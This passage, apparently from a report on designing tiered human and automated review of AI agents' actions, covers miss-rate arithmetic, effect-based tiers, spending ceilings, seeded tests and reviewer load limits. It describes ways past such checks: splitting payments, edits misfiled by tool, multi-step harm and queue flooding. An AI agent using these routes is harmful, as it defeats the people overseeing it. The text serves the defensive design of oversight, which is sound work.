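A harmful action assigned to a low tier may never be carefully reviewed. Suppose 10% of harmful actions fall under an "allow" rule, 60% go to the automated reviewer, and 30% go to people, who miss half of those they see. If the automated reviewer misses 11%, as in Anthropic's trial, about 32% of all harmful actions run. If it misses 54%, as Claude Code's did in November on ambiguous requests, about 57% run. Sending everything to the same people would let through 50%, assuming the extra work didn't tire them. In this example, tiers are safer than sending everything to people only if the automated reviewer misses less than about 42%.

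Sorting actions by the tool they use is one cause of misclassification. Auto mode lets agents edit project files without review because most such edits are harmless and easy to reverse, but in AmPermBench some edits had the same effect as a command that needed review. The company should sort actions by what they change. Any edit to the file that stores suppliers' bank details belongs in the same tier as payments to new accounts, whichever program makes it.

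The rule should count the total paid to each account over, say, 30 days, to catch a large payment that an agent has split into small ones. Someone with several accounts could still get around that, so the company also needs a ceiling on everything its agents can spend without a person's approval. With a ceiling of $50,000 a month, the company can lose no more than that to small payments before somebody looks.

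Totals don't work for harm that isn't measured in money. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, copying the raw rows and sending a file to the auditor each looked harmless. Wu and colleagues list the same weakness for Caper, which judges one command at a time. A reviewer can see the combined effect only with a record of where the data came from.

### Keeping people in practice

If software settles all the easy cases, people see only a few hard ones and may forget what a normal request looks like. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions to people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills.

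Those decisions can also test the automated reviewer. If rules and software settle 12 requests an hour, the company could send a random 5% of them to the clerk, adding about five reviews to an eight-hour day. The clerk should answer before seeing what the software decided. Disagreements would then show where one of them is wrong. Because bad requests are very rare, the company should also add seeded tests to the sample.

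### Limits on each reviewer's load

Tiers alone don't keep the workload down. If the company doubles its agents, the clerk's five requests an hour become ten. Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report for the Australian government, propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, tier and period of time. The company would track requests' waiting times, each person's approvals per hour, the time they spend on each, how often the system escalates, how often reviewers overrule it, and how many seeded errors they catch.

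When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers, and must not lower the standard of review. An attacker could trigger a pause by flooding the queue, so each agent should also have its own cap on requests.

Reid and colleagues don't suggest numbers, but queueing theory gives an upper limit on how many requests a reviewer can answer in time. Suppose reviews take 3 minutes on average and the company wants 95% of answers within a deadline. Under the earlier assumptions about random arrivals, one reviewer can handle about 17 requests an hour with a one-hour deadline but only two with a ten-minute deadline. Urgent requests therefore need far more spare capacity than routine ones.

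Keeping the clerk attentive may require a lower limit on requests, which the company has to find by testing. If the clerk catches 80% of seeded tests at five requests an hour and 50% at ten, the limit should be closer to five, even if every answer arrives on time. Estimating those rates takes many tests, so a small company may have to start with a cautious guess.

### When the top tier is one person

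If the operations manager alone makes up the senior tier, the company has kept a single-approver design for its most dangerous actions. The manager's queue is shorter, but requests still go unanswered when the manager is ill, and a fraudster still needs to deceive only one person. Auto mode has a similar weakness. After three blocks in a row, it returns decisions to the user, who may be asleep or may approve requests out of habit.

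Tiers make a second approver affordable. At $3 per review, requiring a second approver for all 18 requests an hour would add $54 an hour, while requiring one only for the single request that reaches the senior tier adds $3. The company can spend some of the savings on a trained deputy for each manager and on phone calls to suppliers. It can also put urgent protective actions, such as disabling a stolen account, in the "allowed by rule" tier.
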